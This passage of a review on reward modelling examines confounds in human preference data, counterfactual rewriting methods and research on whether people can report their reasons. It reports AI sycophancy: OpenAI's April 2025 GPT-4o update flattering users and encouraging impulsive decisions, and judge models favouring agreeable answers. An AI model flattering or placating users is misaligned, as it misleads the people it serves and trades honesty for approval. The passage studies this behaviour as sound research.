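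They then reversed the recorded preference in the 1,000 pairs with the highest values on the refusal feature and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The headline gain of 37% is in percentage points. Performance in other areas, such as mathematics and instruction following, did not change significantly.

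This is good evidence that training on these pairs made the reward model favour unsafe answers. It doesn't show why people voted as they did, and reversing their votes replaces their judgement with the researchers'. The same change also affects chatbot rankings based on LMArena votes. Of 30 models, 16 gained or lost at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### An environmental preference that may be about relevance

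Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. Their best example comes from Community Alignment, where answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. The losing answers suggest that annotators disliked them because sustainability had little to do with the question. One person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer advised renting or buying second-hand. Another asked how to build a website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

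An omitted attribute can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one answer mentions sustainability and the other doesn't. In 90 pairs the subject is irrelevant, and the answer that mentions it wins 30% of the time. In the other 10 the user has asked about something like low-carbon travel, and the answer that mentions it wins 60% of the time. Answers that mention sustainability therefore win 27 + 6 = 33 of the 100 comparisons, which WIMHF would report as −34 points. A reward model that penalized every mention of sustainability would predict most of these choices correctly, but it would usually mark down the preferred answer when the user asked about the environment.

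WIMHF cannot easily discover relevance by itself, because it embeds the answers without the questions. Movva and colleagues left out the questions because including them barely improved predictions on average. On HH-RLHF, however, a version that represented how question and answer interact raised the AUC of an embedding model from 0.647 to 0.674. The way Community Alignment produced its answers probably made the confound worse, since a model asked for answers that reflect diverse values may bring up sustainability whether or not the user is interested in it.

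Relevance may not be the whole explanation either. The size of the effect varied with annotators' politics and country, which is hard to explain if they were all only objecting to off-topic answers. Separating the two reasons would require comparisons in which sustainability is relevant and only one answer mentions it.

### Wanted and unwanted features

Even a complete list of features wouldn't show which ones a company should want its chatbot to learn. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) starts by separating target features from spoiler features. Target features are the values that training is meant to teach, here helpfulness and harmlessness. Spoiler features are those a reward model might learn by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The study used 17 spoiler features.

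They analysed the scores of a reward model instead of people's choices. GPT-4 Turbo marked each answer in HH-RLHF as having or lacking each of the 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the score, which the paper calls its imprint. The regression includes a separate constant for each pair. This constant cancels out when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's, so the imprint reflects differences between answers to the same prompt:

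score(chosen) − score(rejected) = Σ imprint × (feature in chosen − feature in rejected) + error.

The researchers compared one reward model trained on other datasets with a later version also trained on HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where the later model's scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. In this case, training on confounded comparisons strengthened a wanted feature and weakened an unwanted one, though the later model still rewarded eloquence.

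The imprints of the two target features depend on only 27% of the pairs, because GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same marks for helpfulness and harmlessness in the other 73%. Revel and colleagues also removed any feature that the others predicted too well. This makes the remaining estimates more stable, but if a removed feature did affect the scores, the estimates for features correlated with it will include its effect.

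After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. In some of these pairs, the person may have chosen carelessly or the answers may have been nearly equivalent. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of those it got right both times. But agreement between the two models is weak evidence that the people were wrong, since both models may have learned the same narrow idea of harmlessness. Some of the labels also changed when a different language model assigned them.

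SEAL measures what a reward model learned, whereas WIMHF measures what one could learn from people's choices. SEAL can find only the spoilers someone has listed, so it would have missed the sustainability effect unless sustainability was on the list. WIMHF can find unexpected features, but someone still has to decide which are unwanted. Revel and colleagues also tested their reward model by rewriting answers, which gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than either method's regression.

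### Agreeing with users, and users who are right

A chatbot may agree with a user to flatter them or because the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate these cases in three of the datasets. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit agreement). They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

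| | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. In HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues also used, the preference is much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Their regression included truthfulness, but only as an additive term, so it could not represent a preference for agreeing only with users who are right.

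LMArena provides better evidence of a preference for flattery, because agreement did best there when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. However, these margins don't control for length or tone, so people may have preferred the agreeable answers partly because they were also fuller or kinder. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement in general earns a reward.

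### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was too eager to please. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

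The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-up is even more ambiguous than a comparison, since it doesn't refer to a particular alternative. It could mean that the answer was correct, was friendly, or supported what the user already wanted to do. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem.

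For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 2.0 and a flattering one 1.6, while a reward based on thumbs ratings gives them 0.5 and 1.2. If the thumbs reward is multiplied by 0.3 and added to the main reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 2.15 to 1.96. If the thumbs reward is added in full, the flattering answer scores higher, by 2.8 to 2.5. Training then makes flattering answers more common, even though the main reward is still higher for the honest answer.

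OpenAI's tests before release did not prevent this. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. The user test had much the same weakness as the held-out comparisons for the feeding robot, because it relied on the kind of approval the model had been trained to get.

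OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and doesn't give the weights of the different rewards or isolate the effect of the thumbs data. Other causes are also plausible. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and found that optimising for the reward model increased some forms of it and reduced others.

It's also unclear how much of this was feature ambiguity. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawal, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Some users may have pressed thumbs-up because an answer was useful, in which case the model wrongly learned to flatter them. Others may have enjoyed the flattery. For them, the reward would have correctly identified what they liked, and better-controlled comparisons would have confirmed it.

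## Rewriting chatbot answers to change one attribute

A regression can use only the differences that already exist between answers, but an experimenter can create a difference by rewriting an answer. For example, a language model can add headings and bullet points to the three plain sentences that advised the woman not to lend her savings, while keeping the advice the same. The experimenter can then check whether people, or a reward model, prefer the new version. The two versions are a counterfactual pair because they differ, as far as possible, in only one attribute. If preferences consistently change with the attribute across many such pairs, the cause is probably the attribute itself rather than something that usually accompanies it.

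The difficulty is that language models rarely change only what they are asked to change.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much an attribute changes a reward model's score. The simplest method subtracts the average score of answers without the attribute from the average score of answers with it. But if the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, the result includes the effect of the typos. Rewriting each review to change only its sentiment should solve this, but GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, nearly always corrected typos too, whichever attribute it was asked to change.

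To show the damage, the researchers chose an attribute that should make no difference: whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews got the following scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because GPT-4o has corrected the typos in both. The full RATE procedure is to rewrite the answer to flip the attribute, rewrite the result to flip it back, and compare the two rewrites. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from simple averages and from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed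 close to it.

The side effects cancel out only if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is plausible for typos but less so for length. A language model will often add facts when it lengthens an answer and cut some when it shortens one, so the longer version still contains more facts after two rewrites. The side effects must also add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present.

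Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found that simple averages gave much larger effects for length than double rewrites did. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may come mainly from poor measurement. One of the models, which had been trained to reduce this and other biases, had improved less than the averages implied and may have started to penalise complexity instead.

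### Comparing reward models with people

RATE shows what a reward model responds to, but not whether people respond to the same thing. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to compare the two on five attributes:

- length
- structure, meaning the use of lists
- jargon
- sycophancy, here agreement with the user's framing
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones

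For each attribute, they made 100 pairs of answers and took the majority vote of three people on each pair. They tested four reward models trained on a public collection of comparisons called Skywork, and three language models used as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the attribute. Miscalibration is the share in which its preference conflicts with the human majority. A model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on every pair. For example, if people prefer the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs and the model prefers it only in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but the model's miscalibration is 100%.

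On average, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. Miscalibration was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. The reward models preferred the sycophantic version about as often as people, who chose it in about 50% of pairs, but the language-model judges preferred it in roughly 75–85%.

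The researchers also measured how strongly the amount of each attribute correlated with the choice between versions. On average, reward models moderately preferred versions with more of the attribute (a correlation of +0.36), while people slightly preferred versions with less (−0.12).

The human votes are an unreliable standard for some of the attributes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people voting by coin toss would average 75%. The rate was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so some of the miscalibration on these attributes may be noise in the votes. Agreement was higher for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three voters were the paper's authors, because the questions needed expert knowledge.

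### How a lean in the data becomes a rule

To find the source of the skew, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork training data. When only one of the two answers was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

Even a reward model that learned these tendencies exactly could favor the same attribute every time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a difference in reward of ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64. If two answers differ only in structure, the structured one always scores 0.64 higher, so a procedure that picks the higher score always picks it. Jargon would add only 0.18, but an answer with jargon would still always beat an otherwise identical one without it. A high skew therefore doesn't prove that a reward model has exaggerated an attribute's weight. It still matters, because a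 language model in training can gain the extra 0.64 on every answer where adding a list doesn't lower the reward in some other way.

Experiments also suggest that a correlation in the training data can be enough to mislead a reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding a flattering phrase to part of a training set so that it became a strong but unreliable sign of the preferred answer. The standard Bradley–Terry reward model was generally the least accurate of the methods compared, particularly when much of the data contained the phrase.

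The 65.5% and 54.4% come from ordinary comparisons, where structure and jargon varied along with everything else. The counterfactual pairs suggest that the two figures have different explanations. When only jargon varied, people chose the version with jargon just 20.9% of the time. Perhaps the jargon in the training data came with expertise, and people wanted the expertise. Another possibility, raised by Bharadwaj and colleagues, is that an isolated attribute is easier to notice. People may tolerate jargon until it is the only difference between two answers.

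Structure showed the opposite pattern, with people preferring it more strongly in the isolated pairs than in the training data. They chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did, and miscalibration was only about 15%, so the preference for lists may be partly real. The paper's appendix gives the instruction for removing flattery where the instruction for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying mistake, since the models' 89.5% skew suggests that the versions did differ in layout.

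### Adding pairs to the training data

The proposed repair, counterfactual data augmentation, adds rewritten answers to the training set. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the attribute and used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to include it. Each new pair contains the original chosen answer, still marked as better, and the rewritten answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per attribute, and mixed in some ordinary comparisons for the structure and jargon attributes.

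Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But the averages hide large differences between attributes:

| Attribute | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
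| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved.

Each added pair lowers the weight on an attribute rather than teaching indifference to it. Suppose each answer is described by its quality and by whether it is a list. If the better answer in an ordinary pair is also the only list, Δφ is (1, 1). In an added pair, the worse answer is the list, so Δφ is (1, −1). With equal numbers of both, training from zero raises the weight on quality and leaves the weight on lists at zero. With more of the added pairs, the weight on lists becomes negative. Lowering the weight helps if people don't care about lists, but they seem to like them. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain the worse results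 for structure and sycophancy as overcorrection. Before the repair, the reward models' skew matched people's for structure and was below it for sycophancy, and the repair lowered it for both.

### Crome: pairs that should matter and pairs that should not

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to identify the attributes that should matter for each question. Their method, Crome, therefore doesn't need a list of unwanted attributes. It adds two kinds of pair to the training data.

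The first kind of pair differs in an attribute that should matter. In the paper's example, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the relevant attributes, then rewrites the preferred answer to make it worse on one of them. To make it less accurate, Gemini changes the statement that greenhouse gases "trap heat in the atmosphere" to say that they "make the sky brighter". The original is marked as better than the rewrite. Gemini also improves the rejected answer on one attribute at a time, and each of these rewrites is marked as better than the original.

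The second kind is a tie. Crome takes two answers to the same question and attaches them to an unrelated one. Suppose the two global-warming answers now follow the question "How long should I boil an egg?" Neither is any use, so the reward model should score them equally. The loss for a tie is

−½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward large differences, so this is presumably what the researchers used.) If the accurate answer still scores 2 points higher than the inaccurate one, the loss is 1.13. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal.

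Ties help because the first kind of pair may still contain a confound. If the accurate answer is also longer, a reward model could fit the label using length alone. But a model that always rewards length would also give the longer answer to the egg question a higher score, which the tie penalises. The tie doesn't penalise a model that rewards length only when the answer is relevant, because such a model can fit both kinds of pair.

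A variant of Crome deals with this more directly. It rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping the rejected answer's style, then marks the two as tied under the original question. Srivastava and colleagues found that the content never matched perfectly, but this variant still did best on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model keeps its ranking after changes such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

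### Results on the benchmarks

The researchers trained reward models on about 60,000 comparisons from a dataset called UltraFeedback. They kept only the added pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or uncertain, which gave a training set about 3.5 times the original size. The main rival, RRM, also adds examples, but takes them from answers to other questions instead of rewriting anything. These are the accuracies for the largest set of gains, with a 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers directly:

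| | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

As with the feeding robot, accuracy on held-out data of the same kind does not show the difference. Crome scored slightly lower than ordinary training on that data but nearly 13 points higher on reWordBench. The researchers had to rebuild reWordBench from its published description because the original was not available.

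Crome's advantage over RRM was smaller with a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size, scoring 85.5% on RewardBench compared with 83.5% for RRM. This version of Crome did worse than RRM on the benchmark's difficult chat questions, scoring 65.8% compared with 69.2%. The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each prompt. Harmful prompts succeeded 39.4% of the time with Crome and 41.7% with RRM.

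These results don't show that isolating attributes caused the gains. Gemini chose the attributes, rewrote the answers and checked the rewrites, so the reward model may instead have learned Gemini's judgement of what makes a good answer. The largest gains over RRM were in safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1), where that judgement would be useful. When a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, replaced Gemini, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench, keeping about half of its lead over RRM, and 67.9% on reWordBench, keeping 40%. So part of the benefit, though probably not all of it, depends on which model does the rewriting.

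Training on rewritten pairs looks less promising in a more recent comparison. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) further trained five existing reward models on a mix of ordinary comparisons and pairs that differed in chosen attributes. Average accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard, a test in which superficial attributes can mislead a reward model, rose from 52.5% to 54.5%, though one of the five models got worse. A version of RRM reached 56.8%.

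Liu and colleagues' own method, BiasReducer, reached 60.8% without retraining the network. A reward model typically computes its score as a weighted sum of internal numbers that describe the answer. BiasReducer finds the combination of these numbers that tracks an attribute such as length, and reduces its influence on the sum. It also uses rewritten answers, but only to find these combinations, so rewrites may be more useful for locating a bias than for removing it through training. However, Liu and colleagues built the weaker method as a baseline for their own, so they may have tuned it less carefully.

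### Deciding which attributes ought to matter

Every repair requires a decision about what counts as a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues made this decision once for each attribute, and the pairs they added treated agreeing with the user as a fault, even though people chose the agreeable version about half the time. With Crome, the decision is separate for each question, which has a clear advantage when an attribute matters only for some questions. In the global-warming example, format counts because the user asked for a table, but it might not count for another question.

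But the language model's knowledge limits how good Crome's decisions can be. The preferred answer in the example includes the claim that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest. Cleared land usually reflects more, since forests tend to be darker than the land that replaces them. Gemini's list of what made the answers accurate or inaccurate doesn't include this error.

The direction of a bias can vary too. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer mathematical answers. A fix that trained such a model to penalize length would make this worse. However, this result comes from average scores at each length, the kind of measurement RATE was designed to replace. Harder problems may need longer answers and also get lower scores.

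### Rewrites that change several attributes

Crome's example also shows how hard it is to change only one attribute of a text. The rewrite that reduced accuracy also changed "a complex issue with multiple causes" to "a simple issue with one major cause", but in Gemini's own list, acknowledging complexity is part of completeness and clarity. The rewrite that reduced clarity deleted the explanation of how greenhouse gases warm the planet, which is part of completeness in the same list. Gemini's check was supposed to reject rewrites that changed other attributes, but it passed both.

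Double rewriting doesn't prevent this kind of error, because the extra changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example of a reward model wrongly preferring a vague answer to a specific one. The vague answer is a set of labelled points, such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications", while the specific answer is continuous prose. The reward models strongly preferred structure, so their apparent preference for vagueness may have been partly due to the list format.

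*DynaCF* (2026) uses simpler checks. It shortens the preferred answer if it is much longer than the rejected one, or standardises its formatting. It then discards any rewrite that shares too few words with the original or, for some subjects, changes its numbers. These checks are easy to run and would catch a changed dose or date, but a rewrite could pass them and still sound more confident than the original.

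### When attributes work together

Even perfect rewrites can mislead if the effect of one attribute depends on another. Suppose the woman likes headings in a long answer and finds them silly in a short one:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| No headings | 2 | 2 |
| Headings | 1 | 3 |

Consider a case where adding headings lowers the reward of a short answer by 1 and raises that of a long answer by 1. If half the answers are short, the average effect is zero, and headings appear not to matter. RATE can reveal the problem because it also estimates the effect separately for answers that originally had the attribute and those that did not. If 80% of the answers with headings are long and 80% of those without are short, the two estimates are +0.6 and −0.6. The opposite signs show that the effect of headings depends on something else, but not that it is length. Identifying length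 requires comparing all four versions (short and long, each with and without headings), as in the two-by-two table for the coffee cup.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests possible reasons for a reward model's preference by rewriting both answers in a pair. A language model looks at the two answers and proposes reasons why the reward model scored one higher. A rewriter then adds each proposed attribute to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the reason is right, the first answer's score should rise and the second's should fall. Even after the researchers had trained the language model to propose better reasons, only 38% to 48% passed both tests, depending on the models used.

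A reason that fails a test may still reveal half of a conjunction. As with the coffee cup, adding one half changes nothing, while removing it lowers the score, so the reason would fail the first test and pass the second. In one setting, 65.3% of reasons passed the first test, 58.6% the second and 48.4% both, so about 10% passed only the second. A bad rewrite could produce the same result, so this figure doesn't estimate how common conjunctions are. Each test also compares a rewrite with an original, so a rewriter that tidies the text would make adding an attribute look more effective and removing it less so. He and colleagues draw their bad training examples from reasons that failed at least one test, so their language model may learn to avoid reasons that could reveal a conjunction.

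Crome has a related problem because it assigns labels without asking people which answer they prefer. Suppose an answer about medicine gives the wrong dose in confusing language. Crome can rewrite it to be clearer and label the clearer version as better. A person who values clarity only when the dose is right would see no improvement, and might consider the clearer version more dangerous. But the reward model would learn to reward clarity even when the dose is wrong.

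## Whether people can say which attribute moved them

Crome uses a language model to determine which attributes matter. Feature queries and rationales rely on people's own reasons, but researchers supplied the reasons in most of the experiments, including those with mushrooms and cubes. A real owner who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop has to work out for herself why she did it, and psychologists have argued for decades about how well people can do this.

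### Stockings and photographs

The best-known evidence against trusting people's reports of what moved them comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (1977). Posing as consumer researchers, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

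The researchers made this finding by accident while trying to influence people with the smell of the garments. They also admit that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, so their experiments are a poor guide to how often people are wrong in general. In their defence, they add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

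The stockings are also an unusual case because nothing about the product could have been a true reason for the choice. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may hold off on the items they see first. If so, the last pair might have seemed finer to people, and they might have reported this impression accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a learning algorithm much, because the algorithm has to predict what would change the choice. If moving the stockings would change it, a sincere report about their texture identifies the wrong attribute.

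In another experiment in the same paper, students watched an interview with a teacher who was friendly in one version and cold in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the friendly version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version said that these features had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made the features irritating. Someone comparing chatbot answers might similarly prefer one for its friendly tone and then sincerely praise its accuracy.

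Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. After the researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick, 354 swaps remained. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when everything they reported in interviews afterwards was included. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

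Independent raters found the explanations for swapped choices just as detailed, confident and emotional as those for real ones. Some explanations mentioned features that only the swapped face had. Others clearly described the original face. For example, one participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. They raise the possibility that people also make up the reasons for their ordinary choices, so that a true report would be the exception. Their results are compatible with this but don't establish it. A participant explaining a swapped choice has no true reason to give, because she never made that choice, but when she explains a real one, a true reason may exist and she may know it. The experiment shows that detail and confidence are poor signs of a true reason, so filtering rationales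 by how convincing they sound is unreliable.

### Swapped chatbot answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick with text. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. After half of these choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Participants did not point out the swap in 182 of 200 cases, or 91.0% (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%).

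In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

But most of the justifications were not like this one. Wu sorted them by which answer they seemed to describe:

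| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Described the original choice | 69 | 34.5% | Praised details about Columbus that only the original answer had |
| Described the swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% | Praised a list of steps that only the swapped answer had |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

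In 62% of the 111 undetected cases where the justification could be traced to one of the answers, people gave a reason that described the answer they had originally chosen. They may have barely read the new page, or noticed the swap and said nothing. Language models sorted most of the justifications, with manual checks, so this percentage is less certain than the count of undetected swaps. Vague justifications such as "Good response" are a separate problem for methods that learn from rationales, because they name no attribute even when they are true.

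Wu found that 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven people pointed out at least one during the task, and nine others never objected but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. So the 91% may include swaps that people noticed but didn't mention. Still, awareness didn't help much, because even the people who later described the swaps had let most of them pass.

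The design also made the swaps hard to catch. The justification page showed only one answer, without its label, so to notice a swap, participants had to remember which of two short, unfamiliar texts they had just picked. Some may have missed the swap because they forgot, which is weak evidence about whether they knew their reasons when they chose. Wu acknowledges that professional annotation tools often keep both answers on the screen. Asking for the reason while both answers are still visible seems an easy precaution.

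Many of the preferences were probably weak as well. Participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A person who can hardly tell two answers apart has less reason to object when they are swapped.

The experiment does not fully support Wu's claim that the preferences used to train chatbots are unstable. In ordinary data collection, the label is the click a person makes with both answers in view, and nobody reverses it afterwards, so the study gives little direct evidence about how reliable those clicks are. It gives better evidence about rationales, because it shows that people will sometimes supply a fluent reason for whichever answer is presented as their choice.

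### Checking reasons against real choices

A fairer test looks at the reasons people give for choices they did make. Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset wrote down why they preferred an answer, and Movva and colleagues used these explanations to check WIMHF, their method for finding recurring differences between answers. For 5,000 pairs of answers, a language model judged whether the explanation matched any of the four features that distinguished the two answers. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% for four random features that did not distinguish them.

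This suggests that people often mention real differences between the answers, but it doesn't show that those differences drove their choices. The woman who asked about lending her savings might pick the longer answer because it agrees with her, then explain that it had a clear list of steps. If only that answer had a list, her explanation would match an active feature. Many of the explanations in Wu's study that described the swapped answer would match one too, since they also named something that distinguished the pair. The standard for a match was also loose, since 33.3% of the explanations matched features that should have had nothing to do with the pair.

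Researchers need many choices from the same person to find out whether a stated reason drove a choice. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Each person made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, described by nine attributes such as a home's size and kitchen quality, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices and compared the model's weights with the reported ones.

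The reports were surprisingly accurate. The average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving such people out only lowered the averages to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The researchers also showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid to estimate the weights accurately. The observers did worse than the people who made the choices, so the reports probably contained information that others couldn't infer from the choices.

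People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Some people weigh all the attributes, while others use shortcuts such as looking only at the most important one. Reports of using a shortcut were only weakly related to the shortcuts the models detected (standardised coefficients of 0.22 to 0.27). If this holds more widely, the coffee cup's owner might know that distance and uprightness both matter to her, but be less able to say whether one can make up for the other.

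Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from choices among hypothetical schools. In their first study, 191 people made 14 choices, each among three schools described by seven attributes, such as graduation rate and parents' ratings. Participants then estimated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The correlation between these stated weights and the weights inferred from their choices averaged 0.52. Across all four studies, the average correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.54.

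A perfect correlation was not possible with so few choices. To find a realistic maximum, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to the stated weights, and got an average correlation of 0.79. Real people fell well short of this, but the maximum is probably too high for them because the simulated people never chose carelessly. The mismatch also mattered less in practice than the correlations suggest, since stated and revealed weights predicted different choices in only 16% to 21% of decisions.

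The two papers also measured different things. Morris and colleagues correlated weights across the attributes for one person, while Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and correlated weights across people. Suppose Ann says she gives graduation rate a weight of 40 and parents' ratings 10, but her choices imply weights of 45 and 5. Ben says 45 and 5, but his choices imply 40 and 10. Both know which attribute matters more to them, so they look accurate on the first measure. But Ann's stated weight for graduation rate is lower than Ben's, while the weight implied by her choices is higher, so they look inaccurate on the second. A robot that has to learn one owner's priorities needs the owner to know how much each attribute matters to them relative to the others. If the robot already has a good model of the average owner and has to learn how this one differs, it needs the owner to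 know how their weights compare with other people's.

In both papers, participants saw the attributes on screen with their names and values. A feature query with a fixed list is similar, so the results are encouraging for such queries. An annotator who reads two long chatbot answers has a harder job, because she must first notice the relevant attribute and find a word for it.

### Preferences made on the spot

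People can't report the reason for a preference they don't have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often lack genuine preferences when they give the feedback used to train chatbots. They distinguish genuine preferences from non-attitudes, where people have no view and answer only because they have to, and from constructed preferences, which people form during the task from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people may choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

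They also describe a problem that closely resembles feature ambiguity. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply her own meaning consistently. If the two annotators disagree about an answer, the cause may be the word in the instructions rather than a difference in what they want.

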